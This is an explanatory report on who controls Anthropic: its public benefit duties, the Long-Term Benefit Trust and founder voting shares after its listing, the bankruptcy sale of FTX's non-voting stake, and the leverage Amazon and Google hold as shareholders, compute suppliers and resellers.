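# Anthropic's major investors and their influence under its public benefit structure

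## Who controls Anthropic: legal duties, the Trust and shareholder votes

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. It develops the Claude family of AI models. Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of chips, which Anthropic has paid for largely with outside investment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was an early investor, but its shares carried no votes. Google, Amazon and Gulf state funds invested later, and anyone has been able to buy shares since the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

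Anthropic has weakened the two main controls that shareholders have over an ordinary company: the directors' duty to run it for the shareholders' benefit, and the shareholders' power to elect the directors.

### The duty to balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share sale, defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

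The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each of the three interests. Section 365 of the Delaware code also protects a director whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A board weighing the risks of a profitable model could therefore lawfully hold it back or release it on schedule. Because the duty mostly gives directors discretion, it is a poor guide to what they will decide.

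Section 367 limits who may sue the directors over the balance they strike. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue. Anthropic's listing therefore made the threshold much easier to meet. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, a 2% stake is worth $30 billion, which few shareholders could reach. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, and a group of small investors can pool their holdings to reach that number.

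The people the charter aims to benefit cannot sue unless they own enough stock. Section 365 provides that directors owe them no duty because of their interest in the public benefit. So only investors can enforce a duty toward humanity, and nothing obliges them to take humanity's side. A shareholder might claim that the board gives too little weight to safety, or to profit, but judges must allow directors latitude, so neither suit looks easy to win. Litigation is a weak way to influence Anthropic, and much more depends on who picks the directors.

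### How the Trust came to elect most of the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) controls four of Anthropic's seven board seats. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, with up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it wanted directors with the right "accountability and incentives" to balance profit against its purpose when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. At the close of its Series C funding round, it created a special Class T stock for the Trust alone, which carries no claim on profits but gives the Trust the right to elect and remove certain directors.

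The number of directors the Trust could elect rose in steps, which depended partly on dates and partly on how much money Anthropic had raised. Under one clause of the older charter, a time period began on the day the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. In 2024, observers expected the Trust to have a board majority by 2027. According to Zinner, the Trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026.

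The Trust had the right to elect four of the board's seven directors, but on 7 October it had only three, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and his seat was still empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board on that date. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that outside investors usually buy in private funding rounds, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. With three directors on each side, the Trust had no majority, and under the charter of the time the chief executive broke ties.

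One of the Trust's four seats requires an additional approval, according to Zinner's chart of the board, which relies on the final prospectus. The chart does not name the approver. The Trust can fill the other three seats freely, and the co-founders now control the election of three more board seats. If the approver may refuse candidates indefinitely, the Trust's majority depends on the approver's consent.

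The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. As of October 2026, one place was vacant and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The list comes from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

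These rules give investors no part in choosing trustees. The company's leadership does get some warning, because the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, before they appoint anyone. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust controls most of the board, according to KSL's story.

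Anthropic must notify the Trust before taking certain steps. Two examples that loops gives from the September 2026 charter are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but not a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, goes further and describes the Trust as an opaque body that can stop company decisions. But Anthropic expressly denied in the S-1 that the trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. Both descriptions can be true if the Trust stops a decision by electing or removing the directors who make it.

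### Votes after the listing

Until 2026 Anthropic's founders had no extra voting power. That August, two people familiar with the plans described a new class of stock that would help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had put the idea to its shareholders. Existing investors therefore had a say in a plan that would reduce their own voting power.

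The listed company has five classes of stock. Only holders of Class A and Class F shares can vote on ordinary shareholder business and in the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
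| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where law requires one | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

An investor who owns 10% of all Class A stock has 4.99% of the general shareholder vote, because Class A as a whole has 49.9%. Even an investor who owned every Class A share would be outvoted by the founders' single Class F share. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon, which Zinner puts at 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering, has no general vote because its shares are Class N. The founders can decide the election of three directors with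 Class F alone, and the Trust elects the other four. Issuing more stock cannot dilute Class F.

The founders' actual voting margin is wider than 0.2 points. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which carry votes, Lichtenberg reports. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts filed with the prospectus that give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities' shares. The founders also don't need to keep their wealth in the company to keep control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and could give away 98% and still have a say in how Class F votes.

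Outside investors also lost a board seat. Preferred shareholders had elected Razavi as a separate class. In the listed company, shareholders fill all three seats outside the Trust's control by a general vote, so no group of investors has its own director.

Class N holders have only the few votes that Delaware law guarantees. The main one is a separate vote on charter amendments that would adversely change the rights of their class, which the law gives even to classes that normally have no vote. Amazon and Google could use it to protect the terms of their own stock, but it gives them little power to direct the company. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but it then joins a pool of votes capped at 49.9%.

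Public shareholders would gain substantial influence if the co-founders disagreed. When a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote Class F, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders split 60 to 40 on a proposal, the Class F votes do too, so the Class A vote decides the outcome.

The founders' departure would bring a more lasting change. Class F disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide the general shareholder vote, and with it three board seats. At that point the board also splits into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors stand for election each year. According to KSL, companies once widely used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, though most large American companies now elect the whole board annually.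 A buyer with most of the Class A stock would probably need more than one annual meeting to replace the elected directors, and would still face the Trust's four.

Anthropic says it gives the founders this much power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says the provisions for later are meant to preserve flexibility if circumstances change. The founders' share is reasonable if the danger comes from shareholders who want faster returns, but it protects much less against misjudgments by the founders themselves. Popular AI raises this worry about the concentration of authority in a small group. The Trust is the main check on that group.

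### Could shareholders remove the Trust?

Investors with enough votes could abolish the Trust in its original form, which weakened that check. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent.

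The supermajority rule's designers called it a kind of failsafe, because Anthropic regarded the Trust as a "modest experiment" and shareholders would need a remedy if the trustees misused their position. The required supermajority was to increase over time, as experience with the Trust accumulated and more powerful technology made a firm commitment more important.

Anthropic did not disclose how large a supermajority the failsafe required, and this became the core of the criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published in 2024, argued that nobody could assess the failsafe without that figure. If a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, owned a large fraction of the shares, a supermajority might be easy to assemble, and the Trust would last only as long as they tolerated it. The post also questioned a provision of the trust agreement that allowed the company,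 and groups of shareholders who had owned a sufficient percentage for a sufficient time, to enforce the Trust's terms in place of the trustees. The holding period may have been a defence against activists who buy shares to attack a company's safety commitments, but outsiders could not confirm this because the percentage and the period were both secret.

The same critic soon obtained Anthropic's charter, which is a public record in Delaware, and published its thresholds for changing the Trust. Anthropic has since replaced that charter, and the trust agreement stayed private for much longer. As late as June 2026, a paper covered by Fortune (2026) described an investor supermajority's power to terminate the Trust as a key difference from OpenAI's structure. The paper still concluded that Anthropic's structure was the better model.

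loops found no clause in the charter of September 2026 that let other shareholders override the Trust. The charter did allow Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops reasoned that any means of dismantling the Trust against its will therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. A voting agreement that might bind the Trust in its choice of directors was also unpublished.

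Three weeks later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with the S-1, listed in Rijo's inventory as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The filing answers most of the complaint about secrecy, but it does not mean the failsafe is gone. The S-1's cover describes the Trust without mentioning an override or giving a threshold, and the percentages in the 2024 charter cannot be assumed to apply to a company with different classes of stock.

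If the supermajority rule counts the general shareholder vote, the 2024 scenario, in which a few big investors remove the Trust over the founders' objections, no longer works while Class F exists and the founders stay united, whatever the exact percentage. Class F gives the founders 50.1% of that vote, so outside shareholders cannot reach even a simple majority against them, and Amazon and Google contribute no votes. At a hypothetical threshold of 75%, the founders would need about half of the Class A votes in addition to their own. A rule that counted shares class by class, as the September charter did for converting Class T, could give outside holders a larger role, perhaps a veto.

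*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The share classes make this plausible. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no claim on profits and votes only on limited matters that Popular AI describes as "specified protections". A power to approve changes to the Trust would fit that description, and it would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock with so few other rights. However, the S-1's cover does not confirm that this power exists, and Mowshowitz's summary gives no voting threshold, so his claim is best treated as an informed reading of the filing and not yet as an established rule.

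If he is right, the Trust is more independent of investors than its critics feared in 2024, but less independent of the people who run Anthropic. Employees would have more than a token role, since they greatly outnumber the seven founders, but the vote would still be limited to insiders. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, so one obvious group of potential dissenters would drop out of the vote.

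Employees and investors can also have influence without a vote. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that in November 2023 OpenAI's board used its clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. The Trust has never publicly faced anything comparable. Its trustees could elect directors willing to defy Anthropic's management and financial backers, but those directors would still need staff to run the company and money to pay for its chips.

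## FTX's stake and its sale in bankruptcy

FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, invested about $500 million in Anthropic's Series B round in April 2022, or 86% of the $580 million raised. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time and had raised $124 million in its Series A in 2021.

Anthropic said Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder and chief executive, led the round. The other participants it listed were Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda; Nishad Singh, a senior FTX engineer; Jim McClave; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit.

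Accounts differ on when FTX invested. Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024) gives 2021, while a letter from the US government (2023) to the judge at Bankman-Fried's trial gives April 2022. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the later sale of the stake, probably explains the difference. Filed in court by the renamed Alameda company that held the shares, it lists an "M-SAFE" from October 2021 with amendments in March and April 2022. Under a SAFE, an investor pays first and receives shares at a later funding round. FTX seems to have made its deal in 2021 and received its Series B shares in 2022.

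FTX's investment bought 13.56% of Anthropic, which implies a value of about $3.7 billion for the whole company. By February 2024 the stake had fallen to 7.84%, according to Reuters, although FTX had not sold any shares. Anthropic had raised more money from other investors, including Amazon, which diluted FTX's stake. An investor can usually keep its percentage only by buying more shares, and FTX could not do that after it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022.

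### A safety-minded investor without a vote

Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members worry that powerful AI could wipe out humanity, and Bankman-Fried funded efforts to reduce that danger (Fortune, 2025). He was one of several effective altruists who backed Anthropic early on, when the company and the movement were close, according to a profile of Dario Amodei in Big Technology (2025).

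FTX held preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of common stock for payment if a company closes. FTX therefore had a substantial claim on Anthropic's value but no vote or board seat. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried was optimistic about AI and interested in safety, which made him a good fit. But Amodei had seen enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried's conduct, he said, "turned out to be much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had imagined.

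Amodei gave this account well after Bankman-Fried's conviction, when it was convenient to say he had been wary. Reports on the 2024 sale confirm that the shares had no votes, but Amodei's account is the only evidence for the reason. His caution was also limited, since Anthropic still took the money and publicly named Bankman-Fried as the round's leader despite the red flags.

People usually worry that investors in a public benefit corporation will put profit ahead of its mission. According to Amodei, Bankman-Fried cared about the mission, and the question was whether he could be trusted. Withholding voting rights from investors helps with both problems, because the company doesn't have to predict which investors will turn out badly. No evidence has emerged that FTX steered any decision at Anthropic, but FTX collapsed only about seven months after the funding round, so this is a weak test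 of whether withholding votes limits an investor's influence.

Anthropic's association with FTX continued after the bankruptcy estate sold the stake. Fortune recounted FTX's investment in 2025 when it reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who is Daniela Amodei's husband and a co-founder of the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy. An early link to a large fraud is awkward for a company that asks the public to trust its judgement about risk. But it does not seem to have put off other investors much, as Amazon agreed the year after FTX failed to invest up to $4 billion.

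### From collapse to court approval

FTX, Alameda and related companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 and 14 November 2022. Control of the Anthropic shares passed from Bankman-Fried, who had opinions about AI safety, to new managers whose job was to recover as much money as possible for customers and other creditors. "We are selling the Anthropic shares, as we are selling everything," their lawyer, Andy Dietderich, later told the court.

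The estate first tried to sell its stake in June 2023 but paused the sale after bidders had spent months examining Anthropic, according to CoinDesk (2024). The delay benefited creditors because Anthropic's valuation had tripled to $15 billion by February 2024.

That rise in value became an issue at Bankman-Fried's trial. Prosecutors alleged that he had paid for the investment with FTX customers' deposits, and in October 2023 they asked the judge to keep its current value from the jury. They argued that a later profit would not undo the theft. They also argued that startup valuations are speculative, noting that investors had valued FTX itself at around $32 billion in 2022 and that its shares were now worthless. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried that November. An appeals court later upheld the trial judge's rulings on evidence and said it was immaterial whether Bankman-Fried believed customers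 would lose nothing, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*.

A group of customers made a related argument in the bankruptcy court, saying that if FTX had bought the shares with embezzled deposits, it did not own them and could not sell them. On 22 February 2024 the customers agreed to let the sale go ahead in return for keeping the right to argue later that the proceeds belonged to them. Dietderich said the estate had $6.4 billion in cash, enough to repay any group that proved such a claim.

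Judge John Dorsey then approved the plan to sell. If the customers had pressed their claim to the shares and won, they would have owned part of Anthropic. The compromise left them with a possible claim to cash instead.

### The buyers and the price

On 22 March 2024 the estate signed an agreement with 24 buyers. All of them paid the same price, $30.0045 a share, for a total of about $884 million. These were the largest purchases in the filing:

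| Buyer | Shares | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500 million |
| Jane Street Global Trading | 3,332,833 | $100 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45 million |
| Two Forge Investments funds | 1,026,013 | $31 million |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30 million |
| The 18 other buyers | 5,943,253 | $178 million |

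ATIC bought 57% of the shares in this sale, or just under 3% of Anthropic. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, owns all of ATIC, according to CoinDesk (2024). Jane Street is the trading firm where Bankman-Fried worked before he founded FTX. The small buyers included three philanthropic organisations: the Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Ford Foundation, which spent about $5 million.

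Anyone who objected to the agreement had until 1 April to tell the court, as Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports. Until the court approved the sale, the estate could look for better offers. A new buyer who bid more per share could displace existing buyers, starting with those who had offered the least. The contract let the estate pursue whatever deal would "maximize the value of its estate", and none of these rules favoured buyers who cared about Anthropic's public benefit.

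The March agreement covered about two-thirds of the stake, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Haqshanas's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* reports from the bankruptcy filings that the estate later sold the remaining 15 million shares at about $30 each, for more than $450 million. The share counts are consistent, because if the 29.5 million shares sold in March were two-thirds of the total, just under 15 million were left. The estate therefore received about $1.3 billion for an investment of $500 million. The $884 million that Fortune gives for the whole stake is the price of the first sale only.

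The money went toward repaying FTX's customers. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024) reports that in October 2024 Dorsey approved a plan to repay them in full. Repayment was based on the value of their holdings in November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were very low, so customers missed the later recovery.

The estate also missed most of the rise in Anthropic's value. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). No reliable figure exists for what FTX's shares would be worth at the listing price. Taking 7.84% of the current valuation would overstate their value, because later rounds diluted every earlier holder. Even if dilution had cut the stake to 1%, it would have been worth $9.65 billion in May 2026, about seven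 times what the estate received.

### Anthropic's say over the buyers

The investment bank Perella Weinberg managed the sale for FTX, and bankers offered the shares, which still carried no votes, at a price based on an $18.4 billion valuation of Anthropic, according to crypto.news' *Sovereign funds circle FTX’s $1b stake in Anthropic*. Anthropic's founders took no part in finding the buyers but had the right to reject them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which cites the broadcaster CNBC.

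The sale contract required the papers for each purchase to include Anthropic's consent where its shareholder agreements called for it. The court allowed the estate to sell the shares free of other people's claims, but the transfer restrictions in those agreements stayed in force. Each buyer also had to accept the obligations and limits that had bound FTX, as if it had signed the original documents. Buyers therefore could not gain more power over Anthropic through the sale than FTX had held.

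Anthropic privately ruled out Saudi Arabia as a shareholder while considering other sovereign wealth funds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, which relies on CNBC's anonymous sources. One of those sources said Anthropic's executives had cited national security, and The Block repeats that explanation. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

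The objection did not extend to all Gulf governments, because the largest buyer belonged to Abu Dhabi. The reports don't explain why Saudi money was a security risk and Emirati money was not. Anthropic may have trusted the United Arab Emirates more. Or it may have considered a small nonvoting stake harmless for a Gulf state to hold, but seen additional political risks in Saudi ownership. The exclusion is weak evidence that Anthropic had a general principle about money from authoritarian governments.

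Anthropic also gave up no capital by turning Saudi investors away, because the proceeds of the 2024 sale went to FTX's estate. Any loss from having fewer bidders fell on FTX's creditors. A company that rejects an investor in its own funding round has to find the money elsewhere. The sale is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when it needed the cash itself, as it did when it later considered raising money from Gulf funds.

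The limits of Anthropic's veto are also uncertain. Anthropic could object to particular buyers, but it could not make the estate keep the shares, and the estate had a duty to its creditors but none to Anthropic's mission. If Anthropic had rejected every high bidder, the estate could have asked the court to step in. It is unclear how Judge Dorsey would have weighed Anthropic's contractual rights against the creditors' losses.

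Some buyers in the bankruptcy sale later invested in Anthropic again. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, helped lead a 2026 funding round and lists Jane Street and Fidelity among the round's significant investors. Both might have invested in that round even if they hadn't bought FTX's shares, but a forced sale can bring in shareholders from whom a company later wants to raise money.

By 2026 Anthropic was policing resales more openly. That May it warned that any transfer of its stock without the board's approval was void, and it named eight trading platforms, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Two of them, Forge and Hiive, had organised funds that bought FTX's shares in 2024. Both told Axios they only arrange transfers that the issuing company has approved. Such funds usually pool money from many people, so a company can approve a fund without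 knowing much about its investors.

Since listing on Nasdaq, Anthropic can no longer choose who buys its ordinary shares, the Class A stock. The listing also changed what could happen if another large non-voting shareholder went bankrupt. FTX's shares stayed non-voting when its estate sold them, but Class N shares usually gain votes when sold, so a bankruptcy sale could now create several voting shareholders.

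## Amazon and Google as shareholders, suppliers, resellers and competitors

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, and none of their shares carries a general vote. FTX was also a large shareholder without a vote, but it supplied only money. Amazon and Google also rent Anthropic the computers that run Claude, sell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and offer competing AI models. Their lack of votes does not limit the leverage these other roles give them.

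### What they paid and what they own

Amazon began investing in September 2023 through convertible notes, loans it can convert into shares on agreed terms. It had paid $8 billion for notes by the end of 2025, and paid another $10 billion for nonvoting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, the unused part of a $20 billion facility. This commitment lapses 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which would be May 2029 if the listing counts as one.

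Google bought its first stake in early 2023 for about $300 million and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google promised up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion only if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Google had invested about $23 billion just before the listing, so some of the conditional money had probably arrived. It then bought $10 billion of stock at the offer price. This reduced the amount still available under a linked financing agreement, so the purchase was probably part of the $40 billion.

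Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, takes the two holdings from the final prospectus:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Class N shares | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Share of the company | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | about $161 billion | about $147 billion |
| Paid in | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
| Gain on paper | about $143 billion | about $114 billion |

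These percentages are of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, which were worth about $1.10 trillion at $83 each, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). They can't be applied to the $1.5 trillion valuation in the headlines, which also counts stock options and other shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the offering had exercised their option to buy 147 million more shares. That lowers the two stakes slightly, to about 14.5% and 13.3%.

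### Amazon's notes and the 12% cap

The table understates Amazon's position because Amazon has not yet converted most of its notes. Before the listing, it held notes with a face value of $6.2 billion, convertible into 1.84 billion shares at an average price of $3.37 each. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the actual conversion prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note.

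When Anthropic listed, Amazon converted some of its notes into 293 million shares. The rest became "rollover notes", which can convert into another 1.55 billion shares, worth about $128 billion at the offer price. They convert at the end of a quarter if a cap on Amazon's ownership allows it, and Anthropic must repay in cash any notes left at maturity. Full conversion would raise Amazon's holding to 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company.

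Amazon's 14.6% holding seems to contradict the cap, which prevents notes from converting if its stake would exceed 12%. Most of the holding came from preferred stock, which became 1.64 billion ordinary shares at the listing. Those shares alone were 12.4% of all shares outstanding, so no notes could have converted if the cap used that total. Some did convert, so the contract must measure the 12% differently. It might exclude some of Amazon's shares, or divide by a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. The second explanation fits the numbers reasonably well. Amazon's holding is 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, and Cape Fear Advisors counts 18.1 billion when it includes all the shares Anthropic could issue under its plans and contracts.

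The cap does little to protect Anthropic if Amazon can lift it. According to the prospectus, Amazon "has elected not to waive" it, which suggests the choice was Amazon's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives Google's cap as 14.99%.

Amazon is also a creditor until the notes convert or Anthropic repays them, but this gives it little power at present. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, many times the face value of the notes.

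### Computing power

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage". They average about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion a year for Amazon, compared with Anthropic's total revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

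Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the same payments are about 4% of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 1.5% of Amazon's. Either supplier could lose Anthropic's business without much harm, while Anthropic would struggle to replace either quickly. The minimums also make it harder for Anthropic to threaten to leave, because it would have to pay them anyway.

A supplier in this position could deliver capacity late, give scarce chips to someone else or demand more at the next renewal. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A shortage could affect safety work even if no supplier intended it to, because researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour need the same chips as product teams.

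Anthropic's best protection against dependence on any one supplier is that it buys from many companies. Its filing lists more than $750 billion in computing deals, and more of the money goes to Google's chips and to Elon Musk's SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft (Bishop, 2026, *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*). The minimums it owes directly to Amazon and Google are less than a third of that total. Anthropic also owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 and pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

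Anthropic is less independent than its number of suppliers suggests. One of its largest contracts, worth about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, is with the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom helps Google make its AI chips, so a dispute with Google could also affect that supply. Another supplier, SpaceX, develops language models that compete with Claude. Anthropic can make its suppliers compete for its business, but several of them would benefit if Claude fell behind.

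### Selling Claude through rivals

Many businesses buy Claude through the cloud account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales were 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, their share was about 44%.

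Anthropic's dependence on cloud marketplaces may have started to ease. Their share of its revenue was 48% in the first half of 2026 and must have been about 40% in the third quarter, given the quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz cites. But one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and 40% is still a large share to receive through companies that sell their own models.

A reseller could raise its fees or recommend its own model first. It has an advantage in any dispute with Anthropic because it already has the customer's account and payment details. Anthropic could sell to the same customers directly, but many companies would rather add a product to an existing cloud contract than approve a new supplier. Resellers' fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites.

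Reselling Claude also gives Amazon and Google commercial information. Anthropic acknowledges that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", and that what they learn about its operations could help their competing products. Amazon could use Claude's prices when pricing its Nova models, and Google could do the same for Gemini, which it sells to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers. As suppliers of computing power, they may also see when Anthropic's needs are growing.

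Owning part of a rival only slightly reduces the incentive to compete with it. If a contract worth $1 in profit moves from Claude to Gemini, Google loses about 13 cents through its stake in Anthropic, plus any resale fee, but gains the full dollar through Gemini. However, Amazon and Google would both lose a lot if Anthropic failed. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price from the offer price would cut the value of Amazon's stake by about $16 billion and Google's by about $15 billion.

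These incentives don't all work against safety, because a shareholder that also competes with Anthropic may want it to release models more slowly, while an ordinary investor would usually want the revenue sooner. If Anthropic held back a risky model for six months, Google would earn less from its shares and from reselling Claude, but Gemini might win customers in the meantime. Amazon has more reason to want a quick release if it earns more from Claude than from Nova.

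### Money with conditions

Conditions on funding are the most direct way for an investor to affect Anthropic's decisions without a vote. Contracts filed with the draft prospectus let Google make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets, and Amazon's funding also depends on computing-capacity milestones, according to Rijo. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model because of a safety concern, it could miss a revenue target and lose access to money when it needed it, even if Google said nothing about safety.

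The strength of this pressure is hard to judge because Anthropic redacted the revenue targets and capacity figures. If the targets are well below what Anthropic expects to earn, it could still meet them after a delay. US securities rules allow a company to withhold such terms if it treats them as confidential and they are not material, so Anthropic evidently considers the targets immaterial to investors.

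Anthropic also has far more cash than it did when it made these agreements. The terms Anthropic (2026) announced in November imply roughly $117 billion in new money from the share sale and a private placement, before expenses. Amazon's unused $15 billion is small by comparison, and Anthropic could now miss a milestone without running out of money. The conditions would matter more if Anthropic spent its cash on computing faster than revenue replaced it.

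Google was one of seven suppliers that bought stock in the private placement, which raised $26 billion at the $83 offer price. Google and the chip designer Nvidia paid $10 billion each, and AMD, another chip designer, paid $2.5 billion. Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron paid $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC paid $500 million. The seven received Class N shares equal to 2.37% of the company. Nvidia had pledged $10 billion and Microsoft $5 billion in late 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that Nvidia's purchase fulfilled its pledge.

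Critics call this pattern circular financing: a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Broadcom's arrangement is an especially clear case because Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion solely to cover the rent on chips that Anthropic leases from it. The loan could cover about a third of the rent. Anthropic receives no cash, and its debt grows at 9% interest a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The higher rate lets Broadcom penalise breaches.

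Amazon and Google also stand to get back more than they put in. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon is about six times what Amazon has invested, and for Google the ratio is nearly four to one. The deals have a real commercial purpose, since Anthropic needs the computing power and sells it to paying customers. But an investor that is also a supplier profits when Anthropic uses more computing, even if the extra spending does little for other shareholders or for the company's mission.

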